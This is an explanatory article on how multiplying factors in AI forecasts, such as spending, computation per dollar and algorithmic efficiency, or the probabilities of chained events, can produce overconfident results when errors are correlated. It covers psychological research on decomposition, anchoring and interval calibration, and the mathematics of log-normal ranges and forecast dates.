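# Correlated errors and overconfidence in multiplied AI forecasts

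## What a multiplied forecast is and how it can be overconfident

A multiplicative decomposition is a forecast made by splitting an unknown number into parts, called factors, estimating each one and multiplying the estimates. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) rely on this method because the things people most want to predict, such as when a machine will do most human work, have no history to extrapolate. But there are decent records of how much companies spend on training AI systems, how much computation a dollar buys and how quickly the programs become more efficient, and forecasters can multiply these quantities.

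The most common problem with multiplied forecasts is overconfidence, meaning the answer looks more certain than the evidence allows. Sometimes the forecaster reduces every factor to a point estimate, a single best guess with no range. Other times, the forecaster gives each factor a sensible range but multiplies them as if they were independent, which is harder to spot.

### Products of quantities and products of probabilities

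The best-known product in AI forecasting is effective compute. "Compute" is the field's word for calculation, which people count in floating-point operations (FLOP), single pieces of arithmetic inside a computer. The formula is

effective compute = spending × computation per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Multiplying spending by computation per dollar gives the number of physical operations in a training run, the process that turns data into an AI model. In 2023 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimated that the largest run cost about $60 million and that a dollar bought 4 × 10¹⁷ operations, which gives 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. Algorithmic efficiency also matters, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with fewer operations. Epoch AI therefore defines effective compute as the number of operations a given performance would have needed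 if algorithms had not improved since a starting year. If algorithms have become three times as efficient since then, a run of 10²⁶ physical operations counts as 3 × 10²⁶ effective ones.

Growth rates multiply in the same way. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that each year hardware improves 1.5-fold, investment grows 2.5-fold and algorithms become 3 times as efficient. The product is 11.25, which they round down to tenfold a year, warning that the uncertainty in each rate compounds. Equally credible estimates give a product of about 31. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026, has training costs growing 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar 1.49-fold. According to Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the training compute needed to reach the same capability falls about sixfold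 each year. The estimates cover different periods and do not measure quite the same spending, so the difference does not show that either product is wrong. But over five years, annual growth of 11.25-fold multiplies to about 180,000, and growth of 31-fold to about 30 million.

The other kind of product multiplies the probabilities of events. If an outcome requires A, then B, then C, its probability is

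P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Each probability in the chain is a step. People use such chains to put a figure on the risk of an AI catastrophe, with steps such as someone building a dangerous system, its developers releasing it and nobody managing to contain it. The word "given" marks a conditional probability, the probability of an event supposing that the earlier ones have happened. With the conditions in place the formula is exact and assumes nothing. (Whether people fill it in well is another matter. Critics speak of a "multiple-stage fallacy", the habit of listing many steps and giving each too low a probability.)

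Forecasters go wrong when they multiply the unconditional probabilities of events that aren't independent. Events are independent when the occurrence of one doesn't change the probability of the other. Ferson and Siegrist point out in *Verified computation with probabilities* that events with probabilities 0.2 and 0.3 have a joint probability of 0.06 only if they are independent. Otherwise, it can be anywhere from 0, if the events never happen together, to 0.2, if the rarer one happens only alongside the other.

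### From effective compute to a date

A compute-based timeline turns the first kind of product into a date. The forecaster estimates how much effective compute a milestone needs, projects the supply year by year, and takes the first year when supply exceeds the requirement as the forecast date.

Suppose the largest training run today amounts to 10²⁶ effective operations and the milestone needs 10³⁰. The gap is a factor of 10,000, or four orders of magnitude, an order of magnitude being a factor of ten. Counting this way turns multiplication into addition. Epoch AI's yearly rates of 3.5, 1.49 and 6 become 0.54, 0.17 and 0.78 orders of magnitude, which add up to about 1.5. The waiting time is then a simple division:

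years to wait = orders of magnitude missing ÷ orders of magnitude gained per year

At one order of magnitude a year, the rate Genewein and colleagues settle on, the wait is four years. At 1.5 orders of magnitude a year, it is two years and eight months. If the milestone actually needs 10³² operations, the wait at the first rate is two years longer.

The requirement is the least certain number here, and forecasters have estimated it in quite different ways. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors forecast started from the computation that a human brain performs. Epoch AI's 2023 model extrapolates a scaling law, a measured relation between the size of a training run and a language model's error in predicting text, to the point where a human judge would have to read a great deal before telling the language model's writing from an expert's. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) derives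 the requirement from a trend in the length of coding tasks that AI systems can complete, as measured by the evaluation organisation METR.

Estimates of the brain's computation differ by orders of magnitude, and modest changes in them can move the forecast date by decades, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models mostly drafted and researchers checked. The date can move this much because supply does not keep growing tenfold a year. In Epoch AI's model, a training run can never cost more than a small share of the world's yearly output, and algorithmic progress has a ceiling. Once spending and algorithms approach those limits, each further order of magnitude takes far longer than the one before.

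Ranges around the factors also cannot capture structural uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the equation is the right one. For example, Sarma and colleagues observe that the link from brain-sized compute to human-level AI is "assumed rather than demonstrated".

### Ranges, averages and calibration

Forecasters usually express doubt about a quantity as a 90% range, an interval they think has a 90% chance of containing the true value. Some inputs need very wide intervals. In Epoch AI's model, the default 80% range for the amount of text the judge would have to read is 2,000 to 222,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the top is more than a hundred times the bottom.

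In a toy example, a forecast multiplies three factors, each equally likely to stay the same, double or quadruple over some period. A single factor then ends at 1, 2 or 4 times its present value. The median, the value with equal probability above and below it, is 2. The mean, the probability-weighted average, is higher, at 2.33, because 4 is further above 2 than 1 is below it.

If the three factors are independent, there are 27 equally likely combinations. Seven of them multiply to 8, which is also the median of the product. Only one gives 1 and only one gives 64, because all three factors must take their lowest value or all three their highest. In 25 of the 27 combinations, or 93%, the product lies between 2 and 32, so a forecaster could fairly report 2 to 32 as a 90% range. The mean is 12.7, well above the median.

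Forecasters can't list every combination of real factors, because each factor can take any value in a range, so they use Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the result, and repeats this many thousands of times. The forecaster then takes the median and range of the results.

A forecaster is well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often things happen. About nine in ten of their 90% ranges contain the truth, and about one in five of the events they give a 20% chance occur. An overconfident forecaster gives ranges that are too narrow when estimating quantities, such as "90%" ranges that contain the truth only six times in ten. When forecasting events, they give probabilities too close to 0 or 1, as when a tenth of the things they called 2% likely happen.

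Checking calibration requires many settled forecasts, which don't exist for the big AI milestones. Sarma and colleagues list this lack among the field's main weaknesses. They grant that the crowd of forecasters on the website Metaculus has a good record on short-term, well-specified questions, but doubt that it carries over to unprecedented events. A reader therefore has to judge a multiplied forecast largely by how it was put together.

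### Two meanings of "correlated"

Correlation is the degree to which two uncertain numbers tend to be high or low together. It ranges from −1, where one is always high when the other is low, through 0 to 1, where they are always high or low together. In discussions of forecasts, people use the word for two different situations and often misunderstand each other as a result.

In one, the things themselves move together. Ferson and Siegrist give the example of backup generators that stand side by side, so a single flood can knock them all out. Something similar probably holds for the factors of effective compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model algorithmic progress as depending on investment in compute, since researchers need compute to run the experiments in which they find better algorithms. On that account, if investment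 slowed, algorithmic progress would slow too, no matter who was forecasting them.

In the other situation, the things may be unconnected, but the forecaster's mistakes about them share a cause, so the errors are correlated. Nuclear engineers call this problem the "state-of-knowledge correlation". EPRI's *Treatment of Parameter and Model Uncertainty for Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2008), a guide from the US electricity industry's research institute, illustrates it with pumps. A plant has two pumps of the same type, and the engineers estimate the failure rate of both from the same records. Suppose that, given the records, the failure rate for such pumps is equally likely to be 1% or 19%. The best guess for each pump is 10%, and multiplying the best guesses gives a 1% chance that both fail. But if the true rate is 1%, both fail 0.01% of the time, and if it is 19%, both fail 3.61% of the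 time. The average is 1.81%, nearly double the first answer, although nothing physical connects the pumps.

EPRI found the effect to be small in practice, under 10% in several nuclear plant models, but it may be larger in AI forecasts. A plant's total risk is a sum over many combinations of failures, and the effect stays small when few of the important combinations depend on a shared estimate. EPRI calculated that if the shared estimate could be off by a factor of ten either way, pairs of failures that depend on it must contribute less than about 2% of the total risk to keep the effect below 10%. An AI forecast is often a single product, so a shared error affects all of it.

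Correlated errors can easily enter a forecast. Epoch AI's 2023 model took five of its inputs from internal polls, including the ceiling on algorithmic progress and the gains from specialised chips, and the simulation sampled each one independently. If the people polled shared an overly optimistic outlook, several inputs were biased in the same direction and the simulated range was too narrow to account for that shared bias.

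Errors from a shared source can also partly cancel. Epoch AI's sixfold figure for software comes from a statistical analysis that divides the gains in AI capability between larger training runs and better software. If the analysts credit too much of the gains to one, they credit too little to the other, and the two errors partly offset each other in the product.

### What a false assumption of independence does

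Now take the three factors that can stay put, double or quadruple, and suppose that a single cause, investors' enthusiasm for AI perhaps, moves all of them in lockstep. Each factor on its own is exactly as uncertain as before. The product is not:

| Product of the three factors | Probability if independent | Probability if in lockstep |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 33% |
| 2 | 11% | 0% |
| 4 | 22% | 0% |
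| 8 | 26% | 33% |
| 16 | 22% | 0% |
| 32 | 11% | 0% |
| 64 | 4% | 33% |

A forecaster who assumes independence reports 2 to 32 as a 90% range, but if the factors move in lockstep, that range contains the truth one time in three. The median is 8 in both columns, so anyone who looks only at the median will miss the problem, though the mean rises from 12.7 to 24.3. Lockstep is the extreme case, and real factors will fall somewhere between the columns.

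Ferson and Siegrist show the same thing with a sum. Take two numbers, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 1 and 25. If they are independent, the chance that they add up to less than 10 is about 5%. If nobody knows how they are related, that chance could be anything from zero to a third. Moderate correlations often have little effect on the middle of a distribution and a larger effect on its ends, which matter most in a forecast of something drastic.

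In a compute-based timeline, wrongly assuming that the factors are independent makes the range too narrow, so a distant milestone looks nearly impossible and a close one nearly certain. For example, a milestone that needs the product to reach 64 has a 4% chance if the factors are independent and a 33% chance if they move in lockstep. If the milestone needs only a doubling, the chances are 96% and 67%.

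Multiplying the probabilities of a chain of events gives the wrong answer when the steps all depend on a shared factor, such as the speed of AI progress. Suppose an outcome needs three steps to happen by 2035, and each has a 90% chance if progress is fast and a 10% chance if it is slow. Fast and slow are equally likely, and the steps are otherwise independent. Each step then has a 50% chance overall, and a forecaster who multiplies the three gets 12.5%. But all three happen 72.9% of the time if progress is fast and 0.1% of the time if it is slow, which averages to 36.5%. Multiplying conditional probabilities gives the same result. The first step has a 50% chance. Once it has happened, progress is probably fast, so the second step has an 82% chance, and after both, the third has an 89% chance. The forecaster's 12.5% is therefore too low by a factor of about three. The same method also overstates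 the chance that at least one step happens, giving 87.5% instead of 63.5%.

Assuming that factors are independent can also make a forecast underconfident. If money for chips came out of the budget for researchers, one factor would tend to be low when the other was high, so their product would vary less than independence implies and the forecast range would be too wide. Forecasters should look for such cases, but most of the shared causes that come to mind in AI, such as investor mood and the forecaster's own general view of the technology, push the factors in the same direction.

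## Splitting the forecast and setting a range for each factor

A forecaster first has to decide whether to split the forecast into factors. Someone who wants to know how many operations the largest training run of 2030 will use could guess the total directly, or could estimate factors such as spending and computation per dollar and multiply them together. Splitting is worth the trouble only if the product is closer to the truth than the direct guess. Psychologists have tested this in experiments since the 1970s, with mixed results.

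### When splitting an estimate helps

In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) collected 1,078 estimates of ten quantities from 280 people recruited through a university newspaper. They randomly assigned people either to estimate a quantity directly or to estimate factors that the researchers had chosen and that multiplied to the answer. Six of the quantities were large, at 3.5 million or more, and four were small, the largest about 4,000. They scored each estimate by its error ratio, which is the estimate divided by the true value or the reverse, whichever is larger. An error ratio of 10 means that the estimate was ten times too high or ten times too low.

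| Quantity (US unless stated) | Average error ratio, direct guess | Average error ratio, split estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Car accidents per year | 93 | 1.9 |
| World wheat harvest in bushels | 46 | 6.9 |
| Area in square miles | 34 | 1.7 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 20 | 16 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 17 | 10 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11 |
| Bank failures in a year | 10 | 20 |
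| Immigrants from Argentina per year | 4.9 | 47 |
| Circumference of a half-dollar coin | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Number of presidents so far | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Splitting improved the estimates for five of the six large quantities and worsened them for three of the four small ones. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the gain on the large quantities as almost twentyfold, but that figure is the median difference between the two error ratios. Dividing one ratio by the other gives a median improvement of about fourfold.

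Their explanation is that people have little feel for very large numbers, so they guess something that sounds more reasonable and is usually too small. A split helps when it replaces the unfamiliar number with familiar ones. For the Argentine immigrants, the split instead introduced an unfamiliar number, the population of the United States, which people typically got wrong by a factor of two. The parts as a whole were no easier to estimate than the answer.

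These results favour splitting compute forecasts, which involve extreme and unfamiliar numbers such as 10²⁶ operations. But MacGregor and Armstrong say that, for splitting to help, the forecaster must know the parts better than the whole, and the errors in the parts should not tend in the same direction.

Splitting did little to reduce overconfidence. People who guessed directly expected 39% of their answers to be within 10% of the truth, but only 11% were. People who split expected 33%, and 9% were.

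Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993), in *Divide and conquer?*, studied calibration more directly. They asked people for five points on the probability distribution of each of several almanac quantities. One group assessed the quantities themselves, another assessed factors that the experimenters supplied, and a third made up its own factors. Splitting had no significant effect on calibration or the accuracy of the medians, and it made no difference who chose the factors. According to MacGregor and Armstrong, the participants found the parts easier to estimate than the whole, so ease of estimation is poor evidence that splitting helps.

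Splitting did change the direction of the errors. Direct guesses tended to be too low, and the truth often lay above people's 99th percentile. Split estimates tended to be too high, and the truth often lay below people's 1st percentile. If forecasts behave like almanac questions, someone who multiplies factors to estimate AI's effect on the economy should worry more about overestimating it than someone who guesses the total directly.

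### Splitting the probability of an event

There is less evidence on splitting the probability of a yes-or-no event. The forum post *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak* quotes a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, who found that researchers had rarely compared split forecasts with a control group. They also noted that splitting can reduce accuracy when the parts are less familiar than the whole or when the extra judgements tire people out. The successes in the review mostly involve separating a time series such as sales into trend, season and special events, which has little in common with multiplying the probabilities of steps.

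The experiments in *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* are more relevant. Graduate business students answered 32 general-knowledge questions, some directly and some by way of a related event. To judge whether A was true, a student estimated the chance of A if B was true, the chance of A if B was false, and the chance of B, and a formula combined the three. These answers were more accurate than direct ones and more consistent when the students retook the questionnaire. But the method averages over two scenarios, while a chain requires every event in a series to happen, so the results only indirectly support splitting a forecast into a chain.

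In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested 38 prompts on four language models, using 100 questions about events in December 2024. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. The models' average scores ranged from 0.208 to 0.227. Telling the models to break the event into parts worsened the score by 0.007, and telling them to make a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation from multiplied parts, worsened it by 0.008. Telling them to break up the time period improved it by 0.008. None of these differences was statistically significant, and the models are now two years old.

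A newer experiment gave a better result for splitting. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, took 500 questions about late 2025 and had an AI agent write three to five subquestions for each. GPT-5 researched and forecast the subquestions, and Gemini 3 Pro then forecast the main question given that material. The Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132, entirely because of better calibration. It improved in 94.4% of the resampled question sets, just short of the usual 95% standard.

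But in this experiment Gemini 3 Pro read the subforecasts only as background, and nobody multiplied them. The system with subquestions also did more research, some of it two days later. A commenter on the forum post had raised this problem with all such studies, arguing that asking people to split a question makes them think about it longer, which may be what helps.

### How finely to split

*On Decomposition and Aggregation Error in Estimation* (Mosleh and Bier, 1992) showed that the number of parts an estimate is split into, and the way the analyst recombines them, can change the estimate considerably. Aggregation error is the disagreement between an analysis of the whole and an analysis of the parts. *Aggregation Error in Bayesian Analysis of Reliability Systems* (Azaiez and Bier, 1996), which studied engineered systems, concluded that some such error is almost inevitable.

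In a made-up example, a forecaster estimates the chance that a company will complete a planned data centre, which needs a permit and then a grid connection. With no records to go on, the forecaster might say 50%. If the same forecaster considers the two stages separately and gives each 50%, the answer falls to 25%. With four stages at 50% each, it falls to about 6%, even though the forecaster has learned nothing new about the data centre.

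Suppose that five of ten earlier projects got a permit, and two of those five also got a connection. Laplace's rule of succession, a common correction for small samples, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each count. Applying it directly to the two connections in ten projects gives 3/12, or 25%, while applying it to each stage and multiplying gives 6/12 × 3/7, or about 21%.

| Records available | Chance judged as a whole | Chance judged in two stages |
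|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 25% |
| 10 projects, 5 permits, 2 completed | 25% | 21% |
| 1,000 projects, 500 permits, 200 completed | 20.1% | 20.0% |

Splitting a forecast into stages hardly changes the answer when there are plenty of records for every stage, but when there are none, the answer depends almost entirely on how many stages the forecaster happened to list.

### Anchoring

Each factor also needs a range, and people tend to build one by starting from a best guess and moving outwards. Estimates made this way tend to stay too close to the starting number, an effect called anchoring. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) gives the classic account. Participants watched a wheel of fortune, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, and said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number. They then estimated the percentage.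 The median estimate was 25 among those who saw 10 and 45 among those who saw 65, although everybody could see that the number came from a wheel.

In another of their experiments, students had five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 512 among those who saw 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8, and 2,250 among those who saw the same numbers in descending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Presumably the students multiplied the first few numbers and adjusted upwards, but not by nearly enough.

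Simmons (2010) sets out the standard explanation. People move from the anchor to a new value, ask whether it seems reasonable, and keep moving until they reach one that does, although values further away might be just as plausible. Someone who expects spending on training runs to grow 3.5-fold next year might ask whether it could grow fivefold, decide that it could, and write down 5 as the top of the range without considering 8.

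Tversky and Kahneman argued that anchoring also makes people overrate the chance that many things will all go right. They cite an experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel, who let people choose between bets. One bet paid out if they drew a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red. Another paid out if they drew red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting the marble back each time. Most people preferred the second bet, although its chance of paying out is 0.9⁷, or 48%. Apparently they started from the 90% and did not adjust down far enough.

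Bar-Hillel's experiment can't show whether a written-out chain will give a forecast that is too high or too low. The people choosing between marbles judged the whole sequence at once and already knew the chance of each draw, whereas a forecaster writing out a chain has to estimate the chance of each step and then multiply. So even if people overrate the chance that everything goes right, that doesn't contradict critics who cite the multiple-stage fallacy and say that long chains give forecasts that are too low.

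### How often 90% ranges contain the truth

People's 90% ranges typically contain the truth about half the time, according to McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv in *Overconfidence in interval estimates: What does expertise buy you?* They asked students at the University of California, San Diego, and information technology professionals for ranges about both the university and the technology industry, so each group was expert in one subject and new to the other. Experts and novices were about equally overconfident, because the experts' ranges were centred closer to the truth but were also narrower. Deep knowledge of AI may therefore not protect forecasters from setting their ranges too narrow.

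In *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, Soll and Klayman (2004) traced most of the problem to ranges that are too narrow for what the person knows, sometimes only 40% as wide as they should be. If errors follow a bell curve, a 90% range that narrow would contain the truth only about half the time. In *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, Soll, Palley and colleagues found that people know they lack knowledge but don't know how to build that into their distributions.

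Language models have the same weakness, which matters when they are used to estimate the factors. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) tested several small models on estimation questions from a school science competition, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. On average, the models' 99% ranges contained the truth 65% of the time. GPT-4o-mini's ranges were about equally reliable whether it was asked for 90%, 95% or 99% confidence, containing the truth 63%, 59% and 64% of the time.

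### Ways of asking that widen a range

Psychologists have found that people give ranges of nearly the same width whatever confidence level they are asked for. A forecaster who suspects that an expert's 90% range is too narrow therefore gains little by asking the same expert for a 99% range.

Changing the form of the question helps more. Soll and Klayman compared two ways of getting an 80% range. Some people gave the low and high ends together. Others answered two separate questions, giving one value they were 90% sure the truth was above and another they were 90% sure it was below. The two methods should produce the same range, since each question leaves out 10%. But the ranges given together contained the truth 39% of the time, while those built from two questions contained it 57% of the time. Perhaps separate questions make people think about each end separately. People also give wider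 ranges when asked for values so low or so high that the truth is unlikely to lie beyond them.

Another approach is to ask the forecaster for something like a histogram, which divides the whole range of possible values into bins and puts a probability on each. The forecaster then has to give the extremes some attention. Jonathan Baron, a psychologist who studies judgement, mentions this approach in a reply printed with the blog post *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025). From his reading of the research, Baron thinks no mathematical correction will work consistently, but changing how people think about the question might help a lot.

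Epstein and colleagues found a mathematical correction that worked for language models. They took questions with known answers, measured how far the truth fell outside the models' ranges, and widened the ranges on new questions accordingly. The widened ranges contained the true answer as often as their stated confidence level required. The method needs many settled questions that resemble the new ones, and Epstein and colleagues calibrated on 500. There may be enough such questions for narrow factors like chip prices, though perhaps not for the big AI milestones.

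If anchoring narrows ranges, the forecaster should set the ends before naming a best guess, but the evidence for this is mixed. Bruza, Welsh and colleagues, in *Does anchoring cause overconfidence only in experts?*, describe one study in which a prior best guess led to narrower ranges and another, by Block and Harper, in which it led to wider ones. Block and Harper (1991), in *Overconfidence in Estimation*, still took their data as support for anchoring. Starting with the ends takes no extra work, but on this evidence it is a weaker remedy than asking about each end separately.

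### How the description changes the probability

Probabilities depend on wording too. Tversky and Derek Koehler explained one such effect in *Support Theory* (1994). In their theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and each description calls up some amount of support, meaning evidence that comes to mind. The judged probability of A against an alternative B is

P(A rather than B) = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B))

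where s stands for support. A more detailed description usually calls up more support, because it reminds people of possibilities they would otherwise have passed over. So "dies of heart disease, cancer or some other natural cause" gets a higher probability than "dies of a natural cause", though the two mean the same.

When Tversky and Koehler asked students for the chance that a random death was from natural causes, the average answer was 58%. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their answers added up to 73%. For unnatural causes the total rose from 32% to 53%, so the second group's probabilities added up to 126%.

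A forecaster can unintentionally push an estimate in either direction by describing one outcome in more detail than the other. Listing five routes to an AI catastrophe makes a catastrophe seem more likely, and listing five obstacles makes it seem less likely. In a chain of multiplied probabilities, a step can seem too unlikely if the forecaster describes its failure at length and its success in a single phrase.

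A survey of AI researchers may show this effect. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports forecasts that Katja Grace and colleagues collected from 2,778 researchers in 2023. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines would accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 50% date for every occupation becoming fully automatable was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every job, which makes the 69-year gap hard to justify as a considered view about machines.

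Grace and colleagues did not claim to know the cause, but the occupation question came after a series of questions about particular jobs, which may have reminded people of reasons why some job would resist automation. Only the task question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and some respondents may not think of an occupation as a bundle of tasks. The answers also changed depending on whether the survey gave years and asked for probabilities or gave probabilities and asked for years. Anyone who puts one of these dates into a model should check which question produced it.

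### A procedure

The forecaster should first guess the whole quantity directly, with a range, and write the guess down to compare later with the product of the factors.

The next step is to split the forecast, but only as far as there is separate evidence for each part. The usual three-way split of effective compute meets this condition. Splitting algorithmic efficiency further, into better designs, data and training methods, would make sense only if someone had measured each of these. *AlphaBet* (2026), a system that trains AI agents to forecast, similarly instructs the agent to compute only with numbers found in research, because "a guess run through a simulation is still a guess". When there is no separate evidence for a factor's parts, it is better to leave the factor whole and give it a wide range.

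The forecaster then sets a range for each factor, starting with the two ends. Suppose the factor is next year's growth in spending on the largest training run. The forecaster estimates a growth rate that spending is 95% likely to exceed, after trying to think of reasons why growth might be even lower, such as investors losing patience or a delay in power supply. Say this estimate is 1.5-fold. The forecaster then separately estimates a rate that spending is 95% likely to stay below, say sixfold, and only then chooses a middle value, perhaps threefold. The range is meant to be a 90% range, since it leaves out 5% at each end.

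If this forecaster is as overconfident as most people, the range should be nearly two and a half times as wide, measured in doublings. The range from 1.5-fold to sixfold spans two doublings. Widening it to almost five around the same midpoint gives a range from about 0.6-fold, a sharp fall in spending, to 16-fold. Years of steady spending data could justify a much narrower range. Without such data, the forecaster needs another reason to rule out the outer parts of the wide range.

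Finally, the forecaster multiplies the middle values and compares the product with the original guess. When the two differ, people tend to settle on a number in between, as Donald MacGregor and Sarah Lichtenstein found in 1991. It is better to look first for the factor that causes the difference, because the original guess may reflect something the split left out.

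## Multiplying the ranges

Once each factor has a range, the forecaster has to combine the ranges. Suppose, for illustration, that someone forecasts the effective compute of the largest training run in 2030 as the product of four factors, each with a 90% range from a third to three times its best guess.

| Factor | Low end | Best guess | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest developer's yearly budget | $133 billion | $400 billion | $1,200 billion |
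| Share of it spent on the largest run | 3.3% | 10% | 30% |
| Operations per dollar | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ | 5 × 10¹⁸ | 1.5 × 10¹⁹ |
| Gain in algorithmic efficiency since 2026 | 17 | 50 | 150 |
| Product | 1.2 × 10²⁹ | 10³¹ | 8.1 × 10³² |

If the forecaster multiplies only the best guesses, the answer is 10³¹ with no range, and a reader can't tell whether 10³⁰ is a serious possibility. Multiplying all the low ends and all the high ends gives a range of a factor of 81 either way. But if the factors are independent, this range is far too wide. Each factor has a 5% chance of exceeding its high end, so the chance that all four do is 0.05⁴, or 1 in 160,000. Usually some factors are above their best guesses and others below, so the errors partly cancel.

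### Adding the logarithms

Logarithms show how much the errors cancel. The natural logarithm of a number x, written ln x, is the power of e (about 2.718) that equals x. It turns a product into a sum:

ln(A × B × C × D) = ln A + ln B + ln C + ln D

On a log scale, a factor of 3 either way becomes a distance of ln 3, or 1.10, on either side of the best guess. If the forecaster's uncertainty about each logarithm follows a bell curve, 90 per cent of it lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the middle, so the standard deviation is 1.10 ÷ 1.645, or 0.668. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the middle, is the square of that, or 0.446.

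If the factors are independent, the variances of their logarithms add. If a and b are the errors in two of the logarithms, the squared error in their sum is a² + b² + 2ab. The averages of a² and b² are the two variances, and 2ab averages to zero because b is as likely to be positive as negative whatever a is. The variance for all four factors is therefore 4 × 0.446, or 1.78, and the standard deviation is 1.34. The 90% range for the logarithm of the product extends 1.645 × 1.34 = 2.20 either way, which is a factor of e^2.20, or about 9, in the product itself.

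If the factors are independent, their product has a 90% range of 1.1 × 10³⁰ to 9 × 10³¹, a factor of 9 either way. Positive correlation between the factors would widen this towards a factor of 81 either way. A quantity has a log-normal distribution if its logarithm follows a bell curve. The product of independent factors tends towards a log-normal distribution as the number of factors grows, even if the separate factors aren't log-normal, provided no single factor dominates.

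The same rule works for factors with unequal ranges. If the ranges are factors of k₁, k₂ and so on either way, the range of the product is a factor of K, where

(ln K)² = (ln k₁)² + (ln k₂)² + …

Because the widths are squared, the widest range contributes most. Suppose the forecaster knows algorithmic efficiency only to within a factor of 30, and the other three factors to within a factor of 3 as before. The product is then uncertain by a factor of 49 either way. Learning the other three factors exactly would reduce that only to 30. Halving the width of the efficiency range on the logarithmic scale, to a factor of about 5.5, would reduce it to 13.

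### Mean, median and most likely value

A log-normal distribution is lopsided. In the four-factor example the product could easily be 10³² (ten times the best guess) but can't fall below zero, so the mean is higher than the median. To find out by how much, write the logarithm of the product as m + sz, where m is its middle value, s its standard deviation and z a number drawn from a standard bell curve. The median of the product is e^m. To get the mean, average e^(m + sz) over all values of z, giving each a weight proportional to e^(−z²/2). Completing the square gives

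e^(sz) × e^(−z²/2) = e^(s²/2) × e^(−(z − s)²/2)

The last term is the same bell curve shifted to the right by s, so its weights still add up to the same total. That leaves a mean of e^m × e^(s²/2), and therefore

mean ÷ median = e^(variance of the logarithm ÷ 2)

For the four factors this is e^0.89, or about 2.4, so the median is 10³¹ operations and the mean is 2.4 × 10³¹. The most likely value, where the probability curve peaks, is 1.7 × 10³⁰. "Best guess" could mean any of the three, so a forecaster who collects best guesses from different people should ask which they meant. If all the factors are most likely values, their product is about six times lower than the median.

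A forecast that gives only the median hides the rare large outcomes. Anyone whose costs or benefits grow in proportion to the quantity, such as a government planning electricity supply for many projects of this kind, needs the mean, because the large outcomes make up much of the total. But someone who sees only the mean may take it for a middling outcome, when the actual value has a 75% chance of falling below it. The median better describes what we should expect to see. A decision that depends on a threshold requires the probability of exceeding that threshold instead. For a regulator concerned with runs above 10³² operations, that probability is about 4%.

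Giving both the mean and the median takes little extra work. If the distribution is log-normal, a reader can calculate its spread from them, because the variance of the logarithm is 2 × ln(mean ÷ median).

The mean depends heavily on the width of the ranges. If these four ranges are as overconfident as most people's, each standard deviation should be about 2.4 times as large. The product's range then grows from a factor of 9 to a factor of about 210 in either direction, and the mean grows from 2.4 times the median to about 200 times. The log-normal assumption also fails at this width, because it gives an 8% chance that the developer spends more than its whole budget on one run. The forecaster has to cap that share at 100%, and the simple formulas then no longer apply exactly.

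### When the answer is a date

If a gap of G orders of magnitude closes at g per year, the wait is G ÷ g years. Suppose the gap is 6 and the forecaster expects supply to grow by 0.75 orders of magnitude a year, give or take 0.25. The wait is 8 years at the expected rate, 6 at the fastest and 12 at the slowest. If the range for growth is wider, from 0.25 to 1.25, the wait runs from under 5 years to 24. A symmetric range for the growth rate gives a lopsided range for the date, with a long late tail. If the growth rate is fixed, a symmetric range for the gap gives a symmetric range for the date. At 0.75 a year, gaps of 4, 6 and 8 give waits of 5.3, 8 and 10.7 years.

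Percentiles carry over from growth rates to dates. If there is a 5% chance that growth is slower than 0.5 a year, there is a 5% chance that the wait is longer than 12 years, and the median rate gives the median date. The mean rate does not give the mean date. If rates of 0.5, 0.75 and 1 a year are equally likely, the mean rate of 0.75 gives a wait of 8 years, but the mean of the three waits is 8.7 years. If there is any chance that growth stops before the gap closes, the mean wait is infinite. Forecasters should therefore give dates as medians with a range, and state separately how likely it is that the milestone never arrives.

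The growth rate is also uncertain in two ways, which add up differently over time. If growth is steady but the forecaster has the rate wrong, an error of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year becomes 0.4 after two years and 1.8 after nine. The forecaster may instead have the average rate right, but each year brings an independent shock, such as a chip shortage or an unusually good algorithm. These shocks partly cancel, and because their variances add, the typical error grows with the square root of time.

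| Years ahead | Typical error if the rate is wrong by 0.2 a year | Typical error from yearly shocks of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | factor of 1.6 | factor of 1.6 |
| 4 | factor of 6.3 | factor of 2.5 |
| 9 | factor of 63 | factor of 4.0 |

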